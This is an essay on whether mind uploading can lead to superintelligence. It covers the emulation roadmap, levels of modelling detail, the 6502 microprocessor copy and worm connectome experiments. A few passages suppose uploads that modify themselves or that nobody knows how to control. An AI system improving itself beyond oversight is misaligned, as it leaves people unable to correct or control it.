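# The case against mind uploading and brain emulation as a route to superintelligence

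## Mind uploading and why it was expected to lead to superintelligence

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In its most discussed form, whole-brain emulation, engineers would build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's parts, and how they affect one another, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or even a fruit fly. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported estimates of three to eight years for a complete fly emulation and probably a few decades for a human one.

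Some supporters of mind uploading want backups of themselves that would outlive their bodies. Others see it as a route to machine intelligence. If engineers can copy a brain, they get a human-level mind in software, and perhaps soon afterwards superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain), without first having to work out how minds work.

### The procedure

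The fullest early plan for mind uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

The scan must resolve details of about 5 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres or less, as can the necks of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit (a synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another). Magnetic resonance imaging would leave the patient alive, but according to one calculation that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, the diffusion of water in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times too coarse. Their plan therefore involves destroying the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin sections and image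 these with electron microscopes, which show shapes and connections well but much less of the tissue's chemical state.

Translation turns the images into a database of working parts. Software lines up the sections, removes noise, fills in missing pieces, traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. It must then estimate how each part behaves from what it looks like, for example how strongly a given synapse acts on the next cell. Engineers add equations to the database for how each part changes over time.

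Finally, a computer runs the equations. It needs enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth to simulate the whole brain at once. The emulated brain also needs a body, either a simulated one in a virtual environment or a robot. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, but thought crude fingers and crude eyes or ears might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics.

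Sandberg and Bostrom call the product an emulation, as distinct from a simulation. Suppose a programmer simulates an old video game by writing a remake for a modern laptop, matching the pictures and rules as a player sees them. The remake matches the original only in the situations its programmer thought of. Another programmer writes an emulator, a program that reproduces what the old console's processor and memory did at each step, and runs the original game code on it. The emulator reproduces even the bugs, and its programmer doesn't need to know how the game works. She does need to know which details of the console to copy. Her emulator can ignore the currents in the circuits and keep only the stored bits and the operations on them, because engineers designed the console so that the game depends only on those.

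A footnote in the roadmap formally distinguishes simulation from emulation. Suppose a system with inputs *I* updates its state *x*(*t*) by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own state *X* and rule *F*, simulates the first if, within some tolerance, it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs. It emulates the first only if *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of one system has been paired with a state of the other. Brains do not quite fit this definition, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest initial error grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something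 the original might have done.

In this usage, a system can simulate human behaviour well without emulating the brain. Max Schons, who led a 2026 report on the state of the field, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense "brain simulators", since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it a technical form for general readers in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, measures the top few millimetres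 and writes a program that models them. The patient presses and releases a button to switch between the tissue and the program and check for any difference. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

Later versions of the idea dropped two features of Moravec's. First, his surgeon relies on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" and so does not copy the brain without understanding it. Second, Moravec expected robotics to create superintelligence with or without uploading. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he called it an "annoying certainty" that such machines would overtake people, and he offered uploading as a way for people to keep up.

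Robin Hanson, who had by then spent nine years in AI research and later became known as an economist, expected uploads to arrive before artificial intelligence if designing an intelligent program from scratch proved extremely hard and neuroscientists learned to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. The people who made the uploads would understand these small units and little else. Hanson compared this with porting software, which means moving it to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding it if she knows the language it is written in.

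The Oxford roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 and turned Hanson's supposition into a list of technologies, milestones and assumptions. The organisers deliberately left out theory of mind, personal identity and ethics, and the roadmap describes itself as a first draft. Five years after the roadmap, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) still described the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

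Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, brought uploading to a much larger audience. His website republished *If Uploads Come First* in 2001, and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made uploading part of a forecast, with dates, of a singularity, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the book on a nondestructive way to scan, in which tiny machines inside the living brain would monitor every neuron and its chemical surroundings almost in real time, but they thought the prospects for any nondestructive method were poor.

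### From copies to superintelligence

Emulation appealed to people partly because they thought they could see where it led. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that it had a definite goal and seemed reachable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far artificial intelligence had to go. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who is sceptical of the whole project, describes the rest of the reasoning in *Everything and More* (2022). The plan was to produce human-level uploads cheaply and in enormous numbers, then put them to work on the discoveries that superintelligence would require.

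Speed is the simplest reason uploading was expected to lead to superintelligence. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and Moravec pointed out that computer components in the 1980s already switched billions of times a second. He imagined an upload turning a control from "slow" to "fast" and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a month in the outside world would feel like a lifetime. Human-level thought at such a rate is sometimes called speed superintelligence, even if no single thought is beyond a human's ability. Assuming that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second and that engineers can build computers atom by atom, Hanson calculated that an upload could live in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, move and think about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts.

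Copying matters at least as much as speed. If a computer can copy an upload's state to a second machine, the result is a second worker who already knows the first one's profession. Hanson concluded that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided someone paid. The effects of speed and copying multiply, so at Moravec's speed, a thousand copies of one good engineer would do a million subjective years of work each calendar year.

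The last step is to have this workforce work on the design of minds. Uploaded neuroscientists and programmers might find ways to improve themselves, and the improved versions might find more. The process could become self-reinforcing, as David Chalmers and others have argued it would. Moravec supposed that an upload would begin by changing its own program. It would first make itself get bored more slowly, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed would otherwise find the world intolerable, and then enlarge its short-term memory.

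Unlike the other two steps, deliberately improving a program requires an engineer to know which part does what. She can run it faster or copy it without knowing anything about what is in it. Hanson seems to have seen this. He placed substantial changes to the brain's design at the end of the upload era, when people "may learn enough about the high-level organization of our brains" to make them. He also mentioned, but did not recommend, the cruder method of altering an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, seeing what happens, and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point.

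### What uploading assumes about minds

Four philosophical terms recur in these arguments. Physicalism is the view that everything depends on the physical, so two people's minds could not differ without some physical difference between them. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, whatever it is made of. On this view, a belief is whatever perception produces, reasoning draws on and desire turns into action. Computationalism is the view that mental processes are computations. Multiple realizability is the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems, such as neurons and silicon.

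The assumptions an upload requires depend on what people want from it. An upload that only has to behave like the original requires very few. Sandberg and Bostrom require that a computer be able to calculate whatever brain activity affects behaviour, and they think an emulation good enough to do a person's job rests on no strong metaphysical assumption. Their requirement is weaker than computationalism, since a computer's ability to calculate the orbit of Mars doesn't imply that Mars is computing anything.

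An upload can have the original's mental states only if those states are multiply realizable, meaning that a computer could have them as well as a brain. The usual reason for believing this is functionalism, which Mandelbaum finds reasonable for belief but much more doubtful for the experience of seeing something as green.

Believing that an upload could be conscious doesn't require physicalism. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, holds that consciousness involves something in nature beyond the physical, but he also thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious. Someone who rejects uploading because they reject physicalism therefore needs a further argument.

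### What it means not to know what we are uploading

If engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, they may not know what they have copied. This worry includes separate doubts about the brain, the mind and the behaviour of the finished system, and resolving one may not resolve the others.

Nobody knows which physical features of the brain an emulation would have to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that has all the *relevant* properties of the original, and they call it a crucial issue which properties those are. A programmer emulating a games console can look them up, but no manual exists for the brain. The relevant properties might be just the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. They might also include neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons and synapses respond, or they could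 go down to single molecules. Feasibility depends heavily on the level of detail required. Mandelbaum regards mapping the wiring as extremely difficult but feasible engineering, and molecule-for-molecule duplication as hopeless even in the medium to long term.

If the sentence is read as a doubt about the mind, it means that nobody knows which mental properties an upload would keep. Memories and skills might survive the transfer while phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, did not. Functionalists expect an upload with the right causal organisation to be conscious. On a biological theory, consciousness depends on specific biological machinery, so the right computation alone is not enough. Testing will not easily settle this, because an upload that behaves exactly like its original will say it is conscious whether or not it is, and, as Chalmers notes, we have no "consciousness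 meter". He also asks whether the upload, conscious or not, would be the same person.

The doubt about behaviour is that nobody knows what an upload would want and do, or how to improve it. In its first hour, a faithful copy would probably want what the original person wanted. This is less clear after centuries of subjective time, by which point Hanson allowed that uploads might go mad "in some now unknown way". It would not be true of an unfaithful copy, and Mandelbaum fears that uploads without ordinary beliefs and desires would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control. Moravec describes an upload that simply turns down its own boredom, but the human brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, on Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, and a scan would not show which ones produce boredom.

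People who hope to survive by uploading need above all to know whether their consciousness and identity would transfer. Those who want superintelligence could in principle ignore both questions, as long as the uploads work hard and can be improved. Mandelbaum thinks this dismisses consciousness too quickly, because wanting to do anything may itself involve feeling, so an upload that felt nothing might have no motive to work.

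### Two uses of the word "upload"

Several of these disputes are harder to follow because "upload" can mean either a procedure or its success. Chalmers uses "uploading" to mean the migration from brain to computer, and treats whether the person survives it as a separate question. Hanson uses "upload" for a model that already responds as the original brain would, and "proto-uploads" for models that fall short on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion.

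Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success in brain emulation. The lowest levels are an inventory of parts and a complete scan, which they do not count as emulations. The next are a model that shows brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep, one that behaves and learns as a member of the species does, and one recognisable as a particular individual. The highest are a model that can fill a person's social role, one that has that person's conscious states, and one that is a continuation of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom set these last criteria aside as poorly understood, and say it is not obvious how they relate to each other or whether meeting the lower levels guarantees them.

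An "upload" here is the running system that results from emulating one individual's brain, whether or not it is conscious or the same person as the original. A "connectome-only upload" is one for which engineers copied only the wiring. This distinction resolves some apparent contradictions. Hanson writes that an upload must act just as if it feels, while Mandelbaum writes that uploads may have no desires and do nothing. Hanson is describing a model that has by definition passed the behavioural test, whereas Mandelbaum is describing a connectome-only upload, which may never pass it. Chalmers's case for conscious uploads also assumes a perfect upload, in which every relevant component has a computational counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. A person whose scan missed the chemistry could accept his whole argument and still have no reason to think it applied to her.

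## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

A philosopher imagining a perfect upload can stipulate that it has every relevant component, but an engineer has to find out which components are relevant. Supporters of whole-brain emulation think she can do this without a theory of the mind, much as a clerk can photocopy a letter in a language he doesn't read. The comparison is fair, but the photocopier's designers knew that readers care about the ink and not the fibres in the paper. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone has, or could get, the equivalent knowledge of the brain.

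### The argument for copying without understanding

The supporters' central assumption is nonorganicism, the idea that an organism can be copied without being understood. The name contrasts with organicism, the view in biology that nobody can understand an organism just by studying its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom list nonorganicism among the assumptions of their roadmap. In a 2013 paper that Mandelbaum quotes in *Everything and More*, Sandberg states it as the assumption that "total understanding of the brain is not needed", only an understanding of the component parts and how they interact.

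It is easier to assess nonorganicism as the conclusion of an argument that uses the roadmap's other assumptions as premises:

1. What a brain does follows from its parts, their states and the ways they affect each other.
2. At some scale between single atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore the finer details and still behave as the brain would (scale separation).
3. Neuroscientists can learn how the parts at that scale work, well enough to simulate them accurately.
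4. So engineers who have a record of the parts, and the rules by which they change, can copy a brain without a theory of how the whole produces a mind.

According to the premises, emulating a brain requires a great deal of knowledge, all of it about the brain's parts. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals from knowing why it is organised as it is. They think neuroscientists could learn everything about the parts and their interactions without understanding how these produce intelligence or consciousness. Suppose the brain combines separate features into a single concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A programmer who had never heard of this theory would still reproduce the rhythm, provided that it arises from the properties of the neurons and she had copied those correctly.

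### From parts to behaviour

Premise 1 is hard to deny outright, because denying it means saying that two brains could match in every part and interaction and still act differently. Sandberg and Bostrom think a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough even if, as a few theorists have proposed, the mind depends on quantum effects. They also expect attempts at emulation to expose any serious error in their assumptions about computability. In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores likewise expects the technology to be useful to philosophers.

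Some philosophers object that the brain is the wrong thing to copy, or that copying it alone isn't enough. The embodied view of the mind holds that moving the body is part of thinking, and the extended view holds that using objects such as a phone is too. Mandelbaum, a critic of uploading, doesn't regard this as a deep obstacle. If these philosophers are right, engineers must also include a body and some objects, which is easy compared with copying a brain.

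Engineers can't use premise 1 on its own. It implies that a copy of every particle in a brain would behave correctly, but nobody can make one, so a practical copy has to leave things out. Sandberg and Bostrom note that quantum physics may rule out the scan a full copy would need, however good computers become.

### Scale separation and the levels of detail

A system shows scale separation when its large-scale or slow behavior doesn't depend on the details at a smaller or faster scale. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following individual atoms, and the logic in a games console doesn't depend on the exact currents. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict their large movements without also simulating the small ones.

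Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain, like a turbulent fluid, has no scale below which the details can be summarised. They suggest several scales that might work. A model might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse transmits signals and how its strength changes. Failing that, it might track chemical concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could leave out single neurons and represent only minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex.

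In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues from evolution that a suitable scale exists. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the argument at length in a sceptical essay, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Evolution shaped the brain to process signals robustly, so Hanson infers that the physical variables that carry signals are mostly isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't. He adds that engineers have already relied on this isolation to build artificial ears and eyes. People also keep thinking despite a lot of noise in their brains, which supports his case.

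This is decent evidence that thought doesn't depend on the position of each molecule, but weaker evidence that a model can leave out a whole kind of process. Random disturbances tend to average out, whereas an omission can push behaviour in the same direction every time. Alcohol, for example, noticeably changes a drinker's behaviour by slightly altering the brain's chemistry, while leaving its wiring more or less as it was. The brain can also amplify small causes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which researchers influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons. That result doesn't refute scale separation, because a model of individual neurons could accommodate it, but it does count against coarser models.

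The roadmap's list of possible levels, which it adapts from one that John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop, runs from the most abstract to the most detailed:

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, and the connections between them |
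| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity as an average over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The above, plus the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | The above, plus ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
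| 7 | Proteome | The above, plus protein concentrations and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The above, plus how proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The above, plus where those structures are and the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The above, plus the position of each molecule |
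| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that the level of detail needed was somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything its cells compute. These were the guesses of a small group in 2007, and the roadmap treats them as a working assumption.

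Engineers can partly make up for not understanding the brain by simulating it in more detail. At level 1 or 2, a modeller has to understand what whole brain areas compute, which is likely to be extremely complicated. Near the bottom of the list, she has to understand little more than basic mechanics, but she needs enormous amounts of data and far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

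### Choosing the level

Premise 2 is only that some suitable scale exists, but engineers have to choose a particular one before they know what to scan. Mandelbaum raises this problem with the roadmap's definition of an emulation as a model with all the relevant properties. To call a property irrelevant, one has to know that leaving it out would make no difference to anything that matters. That depends on what the property does for the whole system, which a theory of the parts alone can't explain. A biochemist could describe a protein perfectly without knowing whether anyone's memories depend on it. So the method seems to need part of the theory it was meant to do without.

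The right level of detail also depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a program can get the result of a calculation without imitating every step the original computer took, but may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. Likewise, an upload meant to do someone's job may need a different level of detail from one meant to remember her childhood. Mandelbaum argues that the level needed for a conscious upload depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

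Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because engineers need theories to recognise which data matter. But they think engineers need far less than a full understanding of the mind, and can get much of what they need by trial and error. A team could emulate a small piece of nervous system, such as a retina, at several levels of detail and compare each version with the living tissue. If the level 4 version did everything it should, the team would know that level 4 is detailed enough for a retina, without having proved it from theory.

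The roadmap would then have engineers emulate whole animals. They might start with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, then move to a snail or an insect, then mice or rats, then larger mammals and finally people. The snail or insect would be an important test because it can learn. Experimenters could train it before the scan and see whether the emulation remembered its training.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the level must come from a finished theory of the mind, but the experimenter still needs a standard of success. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that an emulation only has to match the tissue's computationally relevant functions, not every detail, so she has to know what those functions are before she can decide whether a trial has succeeded. She roughly knows them for a retina, which Sandberg and Bostrom recommend partly because neuroscientists understand it fairly well. They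 warn that the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, would be harder to work with because nobody has properly characterised its inputs, outputs and function.

Success in small animals may also fail to carry over to people. The field's *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* covers animals from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion, nearly 300 million times as many. The difference in what the brains do is probably more important. If an emulated worm crawled and fed like a real one, its builders would know they had found the right level of detail for crawling and feeding. They would learn little about the level needed to preserve a person's sense of humour or her memory of a conversation thirty years ago. If human memory depends on some slow chemical process that crawling doesn't use, engineers who chose their level by testing worms would leave it out. Emulating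 trained insects, and dogs whose owners know them well, would narrow the gap. But no animal has a human autobiography, so engineers could test whether emulation preserves one only by emulating a human.

Failures in small animals are also hard to interpret. As of 2023, Byrnes believed nobody could reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from a model of its neurons. A reader took this to mean that human uploads were far off. Byrnes replied that the optimist whose post he was answering had personally worked on uploading the worm and knew the problem well. The worm may also be an awkward case. Sandberg and Bostrom say researchers lacked detailed electrical recordings from it, probably because its neurons are so small.

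### Learning how the parts work

Premise 3 requires general equations for each kind of part and the right values for each individual part of the brain being copied. Neuroscientists have made more progress with the equations than with the values. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that we might feel reasonably satisfied with our biophysical understanding of a single neuron, thanks to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on how neurons fire. On the values, Jonas and Kording (2017) point out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that no technique can yet recover a full wiring diagram together with each neuron's transmitters and ion channels and the electrical behaviour of each of its synapses.

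Byrnes doubts that the brain builds its many kinds of circuit from only a few kinds of component. If it did, someone copying a brain could study only the components and have less to learn. He mentions the synaptic triad, a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two. One of the three sends its output through its dendrites, the branches that normally receive input. If the brain has many such oddities, characterising every component could take as much work as understanding every circuit. Byrnes guesses that there are at most a few thousand functionally distinct circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and need them to build the rest of the body too. This is an argument about what to expect, since nobody has counted either the circuits or the oddities.

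His firmer evidence comes from research on one group of cells. While a mother suckles her young, neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, and the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how they synchronised their firing. In Leng's 2008 computational model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, and these spread to neighbouring cells. Someone who cared only about the function could have specified "a pulse every few minutes during suckling" at the start. Building a model whose realistic parts produced the pulse took far longer, even though these neurons are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce.

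Someone who copies a circuit without knowing what it does might model it wrongly and not notice, or notice and have no idea what to fix. Byrnes therefore expects that uploads, if they come at all, will come through reverse engineering. Neuroscientists would work out the brain's learning algorithms, realise what their scans had missed, and go back to measure it. Both approaches, copying without understanding and reverse engineering, would begin by mapping a human connectome.

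All this shows that learning about the parts is slow and that knowing their purpose speeds it up, but not that premise 3 is false. Hanson allows a great deal of time, predicting only that "within a millennium at the most" we will understand in detail how brain cells handle signals.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed copying a mouse's behaviour while modelling almost none of the parts of its brain. Researchers would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial neural network until a digital mouse behaved like the real one. They would largely avoid having to choose a level at which to model the brain. But a network that matches only the behaviour is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it may not match the mouse in situations unlike those in its training data.

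### Copying a microprocessor

Engineers have already scanned and copied one fairly complicated information processor, the MOS 6502. It was used in the Apple I, and close variants ran the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. Its paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, an article about the project. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the circuit from the chips.

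James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) stripped the casing off a chip with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through microscopes, producing 72 overlapping images with a total of 342 million pixels. They then traced the shapes in each physical layer and converted them into a network of wires and 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. NESdev's *The ChipSim Simulator* explains that their simulator needs little more than a list of these transistors and how they connect.

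The copy runs *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and nobody had to give it a description of arithmetic or of a game. The program produces the games by working out which transistors are on and which are off at each step.

Jonas and Kording used this copy to test the methods of neuroscience. They had a complete wiring diagram, a record of every transistor's activity and the freedom to do any experiment, all of which neuroscientists would like to have. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computing students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to a circuit that adds them. Then it fetches the next instruction.

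"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. This stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors, two games for 200 and just one game for 186. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that happened to matter for starting that game and not the others, so it would be a mistake to call any of them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

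The other methods didn't explain the chip either. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several types of transistor in a chip that physically has only one. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over small regions, they saw rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but they explained little about how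 the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording studied the chip running only three games, and only during startup. They thought they would have learned more from tasks that isolated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from chips to brains. Still, several of the differences they list should make the chip easier to explain, since it is small, deterministic and has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

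The 6502 is good evidence that a system can be copied without being understood. The simulator runs without any theory of the whole chip, and these methods did not produce such a theory even with a complete working copy to study. A brain might be copied the same way if its parts were as well understood as transistors.

The team that copied the chip, however, started with a complete theory of transistors. They could recognise one under a microscope and knew exactly how it would respond to any input, which Jonas and Kording say helped a good deal. They also knew what to leave out. Their website, Visual6502, describes the simulation as an idealised digital circuit that ignores resistance, capacitance and leakage and in which transistors switch instantly. These simplifications are reasonable only because the chip's designers had made it digital. The photographs didn't capture one layer of the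 chip, so the team inferred a further 1,018 transistors from the arrangement of the rest of the circuit. Neuroscientists could fill a similar gap in a brain scan only if they already knew what belonged there.

Finally, the team knew what *Donkey Kong* should look like. If the screen had stayed blank, they could have used their knowledge of chips to look for the mistake. Neuroscientists with a faulty brain emulation would have to rely largely on the kinds of methods from which Jonas and Kording learned so little.

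### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding the brain" can mean understanding its components, understanding which level of detail is relevant, or understanding the whole mind.

Understanding the components means knowing how each kind of part responds to its inputs and changes over time. The 6502 team knew all of this. Neuroscientists know some of it and can learn more by experimenting on cells.

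Understanding the relevant level means knowing which parts and properties a copy must include. The designers of the 6502 chip had settled this decades earlier. Nobody knows it for the brain, and experiments on isolated cells can't settle it, because a property's importance depends on what it does in the whole system. Trial emulations can settle it for the animals and abilities that researchers test.

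Understanding the whole mind means knowing how all the parts together produce memory, intelligence and personality. According to nonorganicism, this is the only one of the three kinds of understanding that engineers can do without.

Supporters of emulation may well be right that engineers can copy a brain without understanding the whole mind, but engineers would still need to know the level of detail the copy must reproduce. Critics can't refute emulation just by pointing out that nobody can explain intelligence. They need to show that engineers couldn't find the right level of detail without such an explanation. Engineers probably could find it for a retina, because experimenters can measure its response to light and compare it with the copy's. A person's character is much harder to specify, and it is less clear which details of the brain it depends on. Finding the right level for character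 may require much of the theory that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

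## Whether a wiring diagram is enough

It would be most convenient if engineers needed only the connectome, since electron microscopes can already map it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists complete synapse-level maps for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, so most of the evidence on whether a connectome is enough comes from these two animals.

A working model of a connectome needs rules for how the neurons respond, as well as a list of their connections. A modeller may be able to supply those rules from general knowledge, such as the voltage at which a typical fly neuron fires. But if she has to measure how the neurons respond in the individual brain, an upload based only on that brain's connectome will fail.

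### What the maps contain

Mandelbaum treats mapping the brain's wiring as the feasible part of uploading. In *Everything and More* he describes connectomics as a well-funded programme already under way, and gives the Human Connectome Project as his example. That project scans living volunteers with magnetic resonance imaging, which shows the large bundles of fibres between brain regions at a scale of roughly a millimetre, but not synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Mandelbaum's example makes uploading look closer than it is, though his argument against uploading doesn't depend on it.

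Even a perfect synapse map leaves out much about how neurons affect one another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, point out that anatomy doesn't always reveal how strong a connection is, how fast it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Some cells in the mammalian retina release one transmitter that usually excites and another that usually inhibits, so tracing every branch of such a cell might not reveal its effect on its neighbours.

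Mandelbaum adds that connectomes omit the electrical junctions between neurons. Some maps and models do, but the worm's map includes them, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. Mandelbaum counts this against uploading, but goes too far in saying that we still have little idea what any of the connections are for. Researchers have used the map to work out how particular circuits turn sensation into movement.

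The long delay is also hard to interpret. The 1986 map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and some later attempts to complete it assumed that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution, although they say that recent simulations, which connect the neurons to a body and surroundings, have reproduced basic behaviours. Four decades without an emulation show that the wiring plus whatever else people knew was not enough, but they don't show what was missing.

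Neuromodulation is a good candidate, because a single neuromodulator can alter the responses of many cells at once. Mandelbaum relies on a 2013 review by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who reported that every neuron and synapse in the worm's connectome is subject to it. A modulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, turn a whole circuit on or off, or change the speed of a rhythm. One wiring diagram can therefore support several working circuits, and the diagram doesn't show which was active when the animal died.

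Marder had earlier studied the reverse problem with Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher. In 2004 they reported simulations of a small circuit that produces rhythms in the crustacean stomach, in which very different cell and synapse properties gave similar activity. This partly supports the case for uploading, since a copy may not need every value to be exact. But an engineer who tunes a model until its activity looks right may still have the wrong values, and might find out only when a change in conditions affects the model and the real circuit differently.

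Randi and colleagues tested the worm's wiring more directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active, held each worm still under a microscope, and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. From 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

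They then built a computer model from the connectome and stimulated its neurons in the same way. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and the model included indirect routes for signals as well as direct ones. Pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the *R*² was below zero, which means that the predictions fitted worse than assigning every pair the average response.

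The model's poor fit might have been partly due to wrong connection strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding connections absent from the map. The fit improved but remained poor.

They also tested 18 mutant worms whose neurons largely fail to release neuropeptides. These small proteins drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the neuron that released them. The mutants' signals matched the wiring better than those of normal worms, though still not well, and 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms were not in the mutants.

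The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the wiring model predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for the neuropeptides RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

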